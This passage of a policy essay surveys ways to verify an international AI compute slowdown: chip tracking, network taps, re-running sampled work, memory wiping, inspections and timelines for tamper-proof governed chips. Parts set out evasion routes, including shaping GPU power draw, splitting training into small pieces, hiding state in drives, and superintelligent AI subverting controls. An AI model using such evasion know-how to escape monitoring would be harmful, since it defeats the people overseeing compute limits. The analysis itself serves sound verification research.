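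The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to assess whether the chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The US Commerce Department can then audit where the chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

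The new rule will help only with chips that belong to a known customer. A smuggler is unlikely to install the program, but a chip that disappears from a customer's reports would give investigators a lead.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similarly modest assessment. CSET compared inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only in-person inspections and signal-delay checks met its requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. It still concluded that signal-delay checks have serious shortcomings and would mainly provide leads and raise smugglers' costs.

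CSET proposes that an independent organisation certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers. This would be reasonable for export controls, but China would hardly accept that organisation as a neutral judge of a mutual slowdown.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory for exported chips. It was not yet law in early December 2026, when Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. One mechanism would be enough, so the department could satisfy the law without any change to the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects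 that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee's members want the bills in the defence package.

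In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company might be able to report which country most of its chips are in but not stop a determined smuggler from evading the tracking. Nvidia now requires Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes it hard to argue that reporting the country is infeasible.

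Foster also plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Reuters described an earlier plan under which chips without a valid export licence would not start up. Such a law would be much closer to Aguirre's throttle than anything in the Chip Security Act, though only the United States would control the licences.

A chip's location does not show what it is computing. The owner of a data centre can train a forbidden model on all its chips while every chip passes a check of its registered location.

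### Power meters and network taps

Inspectors can find out what unmodified chips are doing by attaching equipment to the data centre. A power meter is the least intrusive choice because it reads none of the owner's data. The classifiers described earlier can often detect training from signals such as power use, but the owner might disguise those signals.

In one demonstration, an experimenter asked Anthropic's Fable model to train a small neural network so that the GPU's power draw traced the outline of a man lying down. Fable wrote a program that divided the calculations into narrow blocks that drew about 100 watts and wide ones that drew about 250, then arranged them to fit the picture. The program was doing real training, though the outline it produced was imperfect. A large data centre might be harder to control this precisely, but a power meter is still better suited to estimating how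 much work a site is doing than to identifying the work.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to use taps without giving a rival everything they record.

1. The taps record what goes into and comes out of the chips under inspection.
2. A trusted device computes a hash of each batch of records, signs it and sends the hash to the inspectors. The owner keeps the records.
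3. The inspectors later pick some batches at random, and the owner has to provide records that match the hashes.
4. Other computers re-run the declared work from the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

The owner cannot make up an innocent record after the inspectors have chosen a batch, because the false record would have a different hash. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the same design, concludes that both sides could keep using whatever AI chips they own. They would still have to trust the taps, the hashing device and the computers that re-run the work. These are simpler to build than a sealed AI chip, and several different machines could repeat the same check in case one had a hidden flaw.

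Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would initially cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. But taps on these links alone could miss a model that the owner trained entirely inside the building. The links inside carry far more data, and Cankaya expects that taps there would have to be introduced gradually.

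### Re-running a sample of the work

The re-running computers can be much smaller than the data centre. If they have 1 percent of its computing power but work at a tenth of the efficiency because they use different chips, they can repeat one computation in every 1,000. An owner who ran 1,000 forbidden computations would then have a 63 percent chance of being caught, rising to 95 percent for 3,000. This works only if each computation has a size limit, since otherwise a whole training run could count as one.

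Two chips can run the same program on the same input and get slightly different answers, because they may add long lists of numbers in a different order and round differently. The owner can use software that always adds the numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this made its training about 5 percent slower. The checker can also allow for small differences, but a cheat could then hide information in them.

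A matching answer shows that the declared program ran. Someone still has to decide whether that program was allowed, and an owner could disguise training code as something else. The simplest solution is to ban everything except a list of approved programs and models. This would suit a pause on training, when people only need to use existing models, but under a slowdown every new experiment would need approval.

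Researchers have proposed another test that does not require anyone to read the code. The owner registers a fixed copy of a model, and each output must be reproducible from that copy, a small input and a limited amount of computation. A prompt of a million tokens is about 2 million bytes. To continue training a model with more than a trillion parameters, the owner would have to supply the changed parameters and other working data, which might total 10 to 20 trillion bytes. Even heavily compressed, that is much larger than a prompt, so a limit on input size could allow prompts while blocking training. The test looks promising, but it is new, and nobody has established how well it would withstand a serious attempt to break training into small, innocent-looking pieces.

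The owner's risk depends on who controls the re-running computers. Inspectors who control them can be sure which program ran, but may also be able to copy the model, its code and users' conversations. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit secret leaks to a few thousand bits a second for less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. Even then, the owner's most valuable ideas may be much harder to protect than its models. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10,000-byte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds.

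If the owner controls the computers, nothing has to leak. But the inspectors then see only hashes, sizes and whether the results match, so they rely on something like the fixed-copy test.

Cryptography might eventually avoid this choice. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing a model, that the model produced a particular answer. In a small experiment, producing such a proof for one token took over a million times as much computation as producing the token. Proving only a random sample of tokens would make this more feasible, because a site that set aside 0.1 percent of its computing power could still prove one token in every billion. However, specialists say the proof must also cover all the preceding text, which can multiply the computation by another 10,000. Programming mistakes in such systems have also let false statements pass, so both sides would need to check the rules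 of the proof as carefully as any other specification.

### Clearing the memory

An owner might avoid the taps by training a little at a time inside each rack and storing the progress there. Slow links make this difficult but do not prevent it. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained on 20 scattered groups of chips that exchanged heavily compressed corrections only once every 30 steps. If the same compression worked for a trillion-parameter model on a link of 10 million bytes a second, each rack might calculate for 5 minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the results, which would make training about ten times slower. This delay is useful, but a state with enough chips might accept it.

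Regularly clearing every rack's memory and reloading an approved model would leave the owner with much less to send, because any progress not already sent elsewhere through the slow link would be lost. Sending a full model update at one byte per parameter would take 28 hours, so the inspectors would want to erase the memory at least once a day.

Inspectors can prove that a rack's memory is empty by making the owner fill it with something else. They send a starting value, and the rack has to compute enough numbers from it to fill its entire memory. The inspectors then request the numbers at random positions and allow too little time to recompute them. If the owner had kept 1 percent of the memory for a hidden file, 300 requests would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it.

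The engineering firm Amodo tried this and found that it took about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 trillion bytes out of reach. Most of that space was in solid-state drives, which contain spare storage that normal commands cannot address. The unreached space could hold at least five copies of the working data in the earlier example. One suggestion is to move the drives out of the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then use 3 percent of a rack's time, whereas a daily 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work.

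### Amodo's pilot and Lucid's testbed

Amodo is also building a pilot system that combines several of these methods on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the system uses network taps and DiFR, which compares a model's outputs with a trusted re-run while allowing for small numerical differences. Amodo is working separately on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and designing the taps. It wants companies and governments to say which claims they most need to verify, because some tools work for only one claim. For example, showing that a site runs models but does not train them takes different evidence from showing that a training run used the agreed code and data.

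The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The attackers have technical authority over the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. Letting them set the tests is a good idea because a developer tends to test the attacks it has already thought of. Neither the pilot nor the testbed had reported results when Amodo described them.

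Each method exposes something different, and each moves trust somewhere else.

| Substitute | What it can show | What the owner exposes | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and staff interviews | Undeclared equipment, cables and projects | Possibly code, plans and research ideas | Owner shows every site; inspectors do not spy |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened or moved equipment | Building layout and routines | Nobody can copy a seal or fake the footage |
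| Power meters | Roughly how busy the chips are | Very little | Owner is not shaping the power draw |
| Network taps with hashes | A record that the owner cannot change later | Little until inspectors ask for a sample | Taps cover every cable |
| Re-running on inspectors' computers | Which program and model produced an answer | Models, methods and users' text if isolation fails | Owner trusts the isolation |
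| Re-running on the owner's computers | That an answer came from a small, limited computation | Very little | Size limits really do rule out training |
| Memory erasure | That a rack has no hidden progress stored in it | Almost nothing | Test reaches every drive and memory chip |

### Inspectors in place of technology

In their 2024 MIRI report on verification, Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology. Many of the best technical solutions do not exist yet, but each is a way to learn something without entering the building, and a government that lets inspectors in can show them the same thing directly. For example, inspectors who can read the code and logs and count the chips have less need for a guarantee processor's signed receipt. The less a government is willing to reveal, the more advanced the technology has to be.

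AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres. The inspectors could question people about their work, examine equipment by hand, and compare what they saw with digital records. The article argues that this would make a large unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

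This seems right for large runs at known sites, because a frontier run occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks and needs many people. It is less convincing for a small experiment that produces a better algorithm, or for a site that the government has not declared. MIRI researchers also wrote the 2025 draft treaty, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that better AI or new training methods could make it less effective. They also accept that verification might leak sensitive information.

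The main drawback of this approach is that inspectors can leak what they learn. An inspector who understands the code can remember a training method and take it home without taking any files. Companies would be giving their rivals the kind of knowledge that most helps them catch up, and some of it would weaken the cap by making training more efficient. A government might accept this if it feared AI enough, but probably not if it still hoped to win the race.

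Secrecy is a smaller problem within one country. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could require its own companies to slow down with almost no preparation. It could first order a temporary pause in which companies used all their compute to run existing models. Outside auditors with access to the companies could then enforce later limits. IFP agrees that domestic enforcement may already be feasible because the government can threaten legal action, but it worries that China would gain an advantage. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and could steal American methods. That would reduce China's advantage, but would remove it only if Chinese companies depended completely on American progress.

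### Plan A and the Institute for Progress

The AI Futures Project, which produced the domestic proposal, also published a detailed plan for an international slowdown. *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", tells a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. While drafting it, they wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any person. They noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist, so they added, earlier in the story, an emergency programme to develop it.

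Plan A relies on equipment around the chips, not on flexHEGs. Workers would remove the fast network that connects racks for training. Inspectors would tap the remaining links, re-run samples of the work, erase memory and check that sites used only approved models and code. These inspections would reveal a lot of information, but Plan A assumes that most AI research would be open to the other side anyway. If the two countries refused that openness, they would need either better isolation for the computers that re-run the work or kinds of proof that still take too many resources to produce.

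In the plan's most optimistic estimate, 0.1 percent of the world's computing power would be outside the system. If the other 99.9 percent is monitored and the checks make secret training on it 1,000 times slower, the monitored chips could do about as much secret training as the unmonitored ones. Making the checks stricter would then achieve little unless inspectors also found more of the missing chips.

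Keeping the share that low would be difficult. If the world had 20 million equally powerful AI chips, 0.1 percent would be 20,000. The estimated 450,000 smuggled into China would be more than 2 percent. China could declare them under a treaty, since smuggling them broke American law and not an international agreement, but it might be reluctant to admit how many it had. IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and chip supply chain records to look for undeclared sites.

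IFP has a narrower aim than Plan A. It wants governments to be able to slow automated AI research if it crosses a danger threshold, while companies continue to improve products and serve customers. This would require more precise checks, because taps and re-running can show that a site used an approved model, but not whether it used the model for AI research. One technology on IFP's list that could help is a trusted AI that would examine a rival's confidential records, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. Both sides would have to be sure that the AI was honest and could not be fooled, which is close to the problem that provable-safety plans are meant to solve.

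To develop the technology, IFP proposes a consortium led by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would supply test hardware, offer prizes and eventually coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. In its most ambitious competition, each team would run real AI work on a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one. This would be a much better test than asking developers whether their own systems are secure, although a team would have far fewer resources than a state.

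IFP thinks that until such tools work, a reliable international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and that "pacing" could come to mean pausing. Closing the data centres would also delay provable-safety research, which relies on AI. Governments could keep a few sites open for this work and give inspectors unusually close access to them. The specialised proof-finder that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest might be a good system to run there, since its owners would have fewer user conversations to protect and could publish most of its results.

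## Could the hardware be ready before verified AI?

Inspectors and network taps might sustain an agreement for its first few years, and purpose-built chips could then take over. Whether those chips would be ready before verified AI depends on whether "ready" means that a sealed chip works in a laboratory or that most of the world's AI chips contain one, which could take many years longer.

Engineers first need a working prototype that withstands attack. Factories then have to make the hardware in volume, rival governments have to trust it, and someone has to install it on most of the chips that could be used to break the agreement. Verified AI would go through similar stages.

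| Stage | Governed chips | Verified AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | A sealed device runs a frontier chip and survives serious attacks | A capable system provably meets a useful specification in one narrow setting |
| Production | Factories make the device in volume without slowing the chips much | Developers can provide guarantees for general-purpose systems at a bearable cost |
| Trust between rivals | Each side has reviewed the design and taken sample devices apart | Each side accepts the specification, the world model and the proof checker |
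| Installation | Most of the computing power that could break a cap has the device | Most powerful AI in use has the guarantee |

Verified AI and governed chips differ most in the last stage, deployment. If both sides accepted a verified AI, companies could copy it to every data centre within days, whereas governed chips would take years to manufacture and install. The hardware could therefore reach the prototype stage first and still reach most data centres after the verified AI.

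### The published forecasts

In their 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart estimated that flexHEGs would take 2 to 5 years to develop and provably safe AI 3 to 15 years. They used "provably safe AI" to mean formally verifying AI agents, and the AIs that oversee them, against safety specifications that people help to write. They thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

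The fairer comparison is between 2 to 5 years and 3 to 15 years, which overlap. Comparing "under two years" with "3 to 15" would be misleading, because the first figure is for a tested prototype and the second is for a technology in use.

Both ranges assume that governments respond to AI as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They rate both technologies "medium" in feasibility, which they define as needing some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. That rating is hard to reconcile with a wait of up to 15 years, so the top of the range probably reflects uncertainty about whether the research will work at all.

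The two years ended in November 2026, apparently without a public prototype. Scher and Thiergart had assumed political will that never appeared, so this does not refute their forecast. Their figures are more useful as estimates of how long the work would take once governments commit serious money.

The flexHEG engineers Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that it could go into the huge data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. AI development after 2030 might still run on the same equipment. They thought deployment could happen within two to four years if the new parts could be integrated easily through firmware or retrofits. Otherwise it would have to wait for chip makers to redesign their products.

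The table restarts each forecast in December 2026. The 2024 figures are from Scher and Thiergart, and the 2025 figures from Petrie and Aarne.

| Forecast | Published | Duration | If work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrofitted flexHEG, designed and tested | 2024 | Under 2 years | By late 2028 |
| FlexHEGs in general, designed and implemented | 2024 | 2 to 5 years | 2028 to 2031 |
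| Deployment by firmware or retrofit, if integration is easy | 2025 | 2 to 4 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| New chips displace older ones at the frontier | 2025 | 3.7 to 7.9 years | 2030 to 2034 |
| Provably safe AI, designed and implemented | 2024 | 3 to 15 years | 2029 to 2041 |

Scher and Thiergart estimated two to five years for new chips, including the time for those chips to make up most of the stock. This is shorter than Petrie and Aarne's estimate, perhaps because Scher and Thiergart assumed an emergency effort.

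Petrie and Aarne also drew up a plan for an outside group to develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Adapting existing seals and cameras to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, studying existing network cards 2 to 4, and designing an open-source guarantee processor 10 to 40. Developing a way to record what many chips did together and check that the record is true would take about 24. Software that decides whether the recorded work obeyed the rules would take 4 person-years for simple rules and at least 10 more for complicated ones.

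This adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts and attacking the result. The 50 or so people that IFP counted in the field could do it in one to two years if they had the right skills and worked on nothing else. But the plan only aims for an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, so the device could verify a cap but not enforce one.

Petrie and colleagues expected strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols to take "several years". They thought export controls might help pay for early versions. Their main example was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required strict security in some foreign data centres from 2026. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so this source of demand is weaker than they expected, although the Chip Security Act might restore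 some of it. Petrie and colleagues did not estimate how long rivals would need to review each other's designs and build trust, which may be the hardest stage to speed up.

In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited a description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

### AI that writes its own proofs

Formal verification has advanced much faster than the hardware. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that AI's success rate at proving that a given program meets a specification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. He also gave results for a harder task he calls vericoding, in which a person writes only the specification and the AI writes both the program and the proof. AI succeeded on 82 percent of these tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

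Part of the difference probably comes from the tools. Dafny passes many proof steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. All three scores are a year old and probably understate what current systems can do. They also measure what AI can do once somebody has written a specification, so they show little about how hard it is to write a good one.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much larger project. In five weeks, a team of AI agents directed by Hickey and running on ordinary consumer subscriptions produced application software, a verified compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor design. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a chip can execute. Hickey submitted the design for manufacture in August 2026. No person reviewed the proofs or wrote any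 of the code that describes the circuits.

For each request, the agents had to return a program or design, a specification, a proof, a set of tests, and a simpler restatement of the specification. Lean checked that the specification implied the restatement, so the restatement could be weaker than what the agents had proved but not stronger. Hickey spent his own time on what the theorems should say and on the main design decisions.

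The agents' log of design errors in the mathematical part of the project runs to number 256, and includes overly broad claims and theorem statements that contained traps. No incorrect proof entered the record, because Lean rejects such proofs. This is good evidence that a proof checker lets one person use a large amount of unreliable AI work, and that the remaining errors are mostly in the statements.

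Hickey's project is weaker evidence that AI can now produce fully verified chips. When he first submitted the design, it had 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Only 288, or 32 percent, came from designs that Lean had checked, and the agents had written the code for the rest directly. He later submitted a larger revision but had not repeated the measurement. Some later steps, in which software turns the design into a physical circuit, relied on separate equivalence checkers because no general tool could import the circuit code into Lean. The whole design is also small, covering about a quarter of a square millimetre. Hickey is a formal-methods specialist with decades of experience with such systems, and he does not claim that others would get the same results.

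The project also doesn't establish how much overhead verification adds. Hickey's team calculated an overhead ratio but withdrew it the same day, after another run changed it by a factor of 52.

The design took five weeks, and the finished chip should arrive in May 2027, about nine months later. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) argues that AI-designed hardware has no single arrival date. A draft design, a tested component, a working version on a reprogrammable chip, a design that has passed all the checks before manufacture, and a reliable finished system each require different evidence. An AI that can produce the draft may still be far from producing the finished system.

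Faster verification could still save a lot of time on commercial chips. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, cite estimates that verification takes 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. That figure includes ordinary testing as well as formal proof. If verification takes 65 percent of a two-year project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project will take

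24 × (0.35 + 0.065) ≈ 10 months

This would bring forward the date when factories could start making governed chips, but it would not speed up the factories.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

These results support the argument that finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle for ordinary software with a clear specification. The specification can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues note that a formal rule about a circuit must express what the designer wanted and refer to the right signals at the right moment. Checking tools may accept a rule that does neither.

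A hypothetical governed chip is licensed for 10^20 operations and counts them in a 64-bit register, which returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10^19. The specification requires that the chip run only while the number in the register is no higher than the allowance. An AI could easily prove that the design meets this specification. But an H100 at top speed would fill the register in about five hours, and the count would start again from zero without ever reaching the limit.

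The correct specification would also require the register to equal the number of operations the chip had performed. A competent reviewer could find the mistake because the rule fits in a few lines and everyone agrees on what an operation is. Rival governments could each have their experts check the rule.

There is no comparably short rule for a general-purpose AI, because someone would have to define harm and model how people behave. AI can suggest definitions of harm and find inconsistencies in them, but Lean cannot check whether a definition is the one people want.

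Neural networks also have a problem that better proof-finding cannot solve, because a sound proof is possible only if the claim is true. If users can talk a model out of its safeguards, no AI can prove that they can't, however good it is at mathematics. Someone would first have to build a system that has the required property.

Tegmark would avoid this problem by deploying verified code instead of the network. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as such code. If he is right, the systems best able to produce their own verified replacements would be the powerful ones that the slowdown was meant to delay.

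This all favours starting with a small guarantee processor, and there is older evidence that it could work. Dalrymple, speaking as Davidad in *flexHEG*, said that HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, showed between 2013 and 2017 that people could create software with no exploitable bugs. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia also appears to have formally verified the security logic on the small control processors inside its chips.

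However, a useful guarantee processor would be far more complicated than a counter. Petrie and Aarne want it to handle several kinds of cryptography, store months of logs, resist voltage attacks and recalculate samples of the AI chip's work. It might also have to encrypt up to 1.6 trillion bits a second, or control separate hardware that does. Verifying such a processor would be a much bigger job than verifying Hickey's, and even a complete proof of the guarantee processor's logic would not cover the enclosure.

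### Getting it onto most of the chips

Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every *d* months. From a certain date every new chip has a guarantee processor, and nobody retires any old chips. After *t* months, the share of computing power with guarantee processors is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)

If computing power doubles every nine months, the share is 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate, current in April 2025, that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. The other rows in the table show the share for faster and slower growth.

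| Doubling time | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 70% | 91% | 97% | 23 months |
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 94% | 30 months |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 92% | 33 months |
| 18 months | 37% | 60% | 75% | 60 months |

Installation would be slower in practice. If only half the new computing power had guarantee processors in the first year, the nine-month case would reach 72 percent after two years instead of 84. If a manufacturer with a steady 6 percent of production refused to take part, the governed share could never rise above 94 percent. The two years also start only when the first governed chips leave the factory, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would be one to four years after chip makers begin work.

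The percentages can be falsely reassuring, because the share of governed chips rises even if no old chips go away. If there were 20 million ungoverned chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, just 1 percent of them could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months. They could do this whether the 20 million chips made up 40 percent of the world's computing power or 4 percent.

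Petrie and Aarne's estimate also assumes that old chips will become too weak for frontier development within a few years. Chips become too weak because frontier training runs keep growing, which a slowdown is meant to prevent. Under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP, a chip that can help break the cap today can still do so until it wears out, and better algorithms will make it more useful for this over time. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen their estimate, but under a successful pause the estimate might not apply at all.

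A pause that stopped chip production would also stop the share from rising. If the pause came one year after governed chips went on sale, the share in the nine-month case would stay at about 60 percent. Governments would have to remove, lock up or retrofit the other 40 percent. If the 20 million old chips were in racks of 72 and 1,000 teams could each seal one rack a day, the work would take about nine months, assuming the teams had enough parts and the owners let them in.

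Governments could instead let factories keep making governed chips during the pause. This would raise their share of all chips, but it would also leave more chips available for a sudden race if the agreement failed. The option would make more sense if the governed chips enforced the cap themselves than if they only reported their use.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects older chips to keep running for years with limited guarantees or none, even if some can be partly retrofitted. Network taps that record a cluster's traffic could fill part of this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes building the recording device from optical splitters and reprogrammable chips already on sale. Operators with more traffic would add more of the same hardware. The complete device is still only a concept, but it would not have to wait for a new generation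 of AI chips.

### If AI does not wait

Governed chips may arrive too late to enforce a slowdown. In Plan A's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the United States and China delay it. If work on the chips began in December 2026, retrofits might arrive between 2028 and 2030, and redesigned chips would not replace older ones until at least 2030. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would be 25 times today's size by the earliest retrofit date and nearly 400 times by the earliest date for redesigned chips.

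Hardware that arrives late would also face stronger attackers. Scher and Thiergart think mechanisms designed against today's threats are unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI systems that try to subvert them. A device that nobody can open in 2028 may no longer be secure in 2032.

AI could also speed up the hardware work. Petrie and colleagues imagine software-engineering AIs writing the programs that check complicated claims about a chip's work, while other AIs spend at least as much computing power looking for mistakes in those programs. This would help most with the rule-checking software and the processor's logic, and much less with long trials of sealed racks to measure false alarms.

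Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs may take too long, but still think the research is worth funding. Even a few prototypes could let rival states test each other's models without revealing either the model or the test, and a device that nobody fully trusted could add to evidence from inspectors and spies. This is a good argument for building prototypes, but it doesn't justify relying on them to enforce the first slowdown.

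The timing might work if governments began that slowdown without the hardware. An effective fixed cap might gain one and a half to three years. That could be enough time for retrofits if engineers started at once and had few integration problems, but probably not enough to replace the existing stock with redesigned chips. Inspectors would have to enforce the cap throughout that period.

### What has to come first

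A chip that runs only proved-safe AI would have no AI to run until such AI exists, so the first governed chips would have to count computation or report on it instead. An update would add the proof requirement later.

A possible intermediate step is a chip that runs only approved code, such as the exact program for using one particular model on one type of server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take 2 to 5 years. They are much less hopeful about chips that let developers write their own code and block only the operations used in training. They estimate 2 to 15 years for these and say they may be impossible, because the mathematics of training is so similar to that of running a model.

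A workable order would be:

1. Governments count the existing chips and begin inspections, with seals, cameras and network taps.
2. Engineers retrofit a small guarantee processor that records computation, and inspectors check its enclosure for tampering.
3. Rival experts review the design, and factories build an agreed version into new chips, with a self-disabling enclosure if governments want the chips to enforce the cap.
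4. The chips accept a list of approved models and programs during a pause.
5. Once researchers can verify powerful AI, the chips require a proof before they run anything else of that kind.

Governments would have to prepare for the final step when they approved the hardware, because the processor would need enough memory and flexibility to support it. Several countries could check each proof on their own computers and sign a digest of the program, so that the chip would only have to compare the digest and verify the signatures instead of checking the proof itself. This would be much less demanding for the chip, but its owner would have to trust the countries that signed.

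If verified AI arrived unexpectedly early, governed chips would still be useful, because a company with a safe system could not stop a rival from running a more powerful, unverified one. Some systems could then pass the chips' verification check, but if the earlier steps were unfinished, the rival could use chips without that check.
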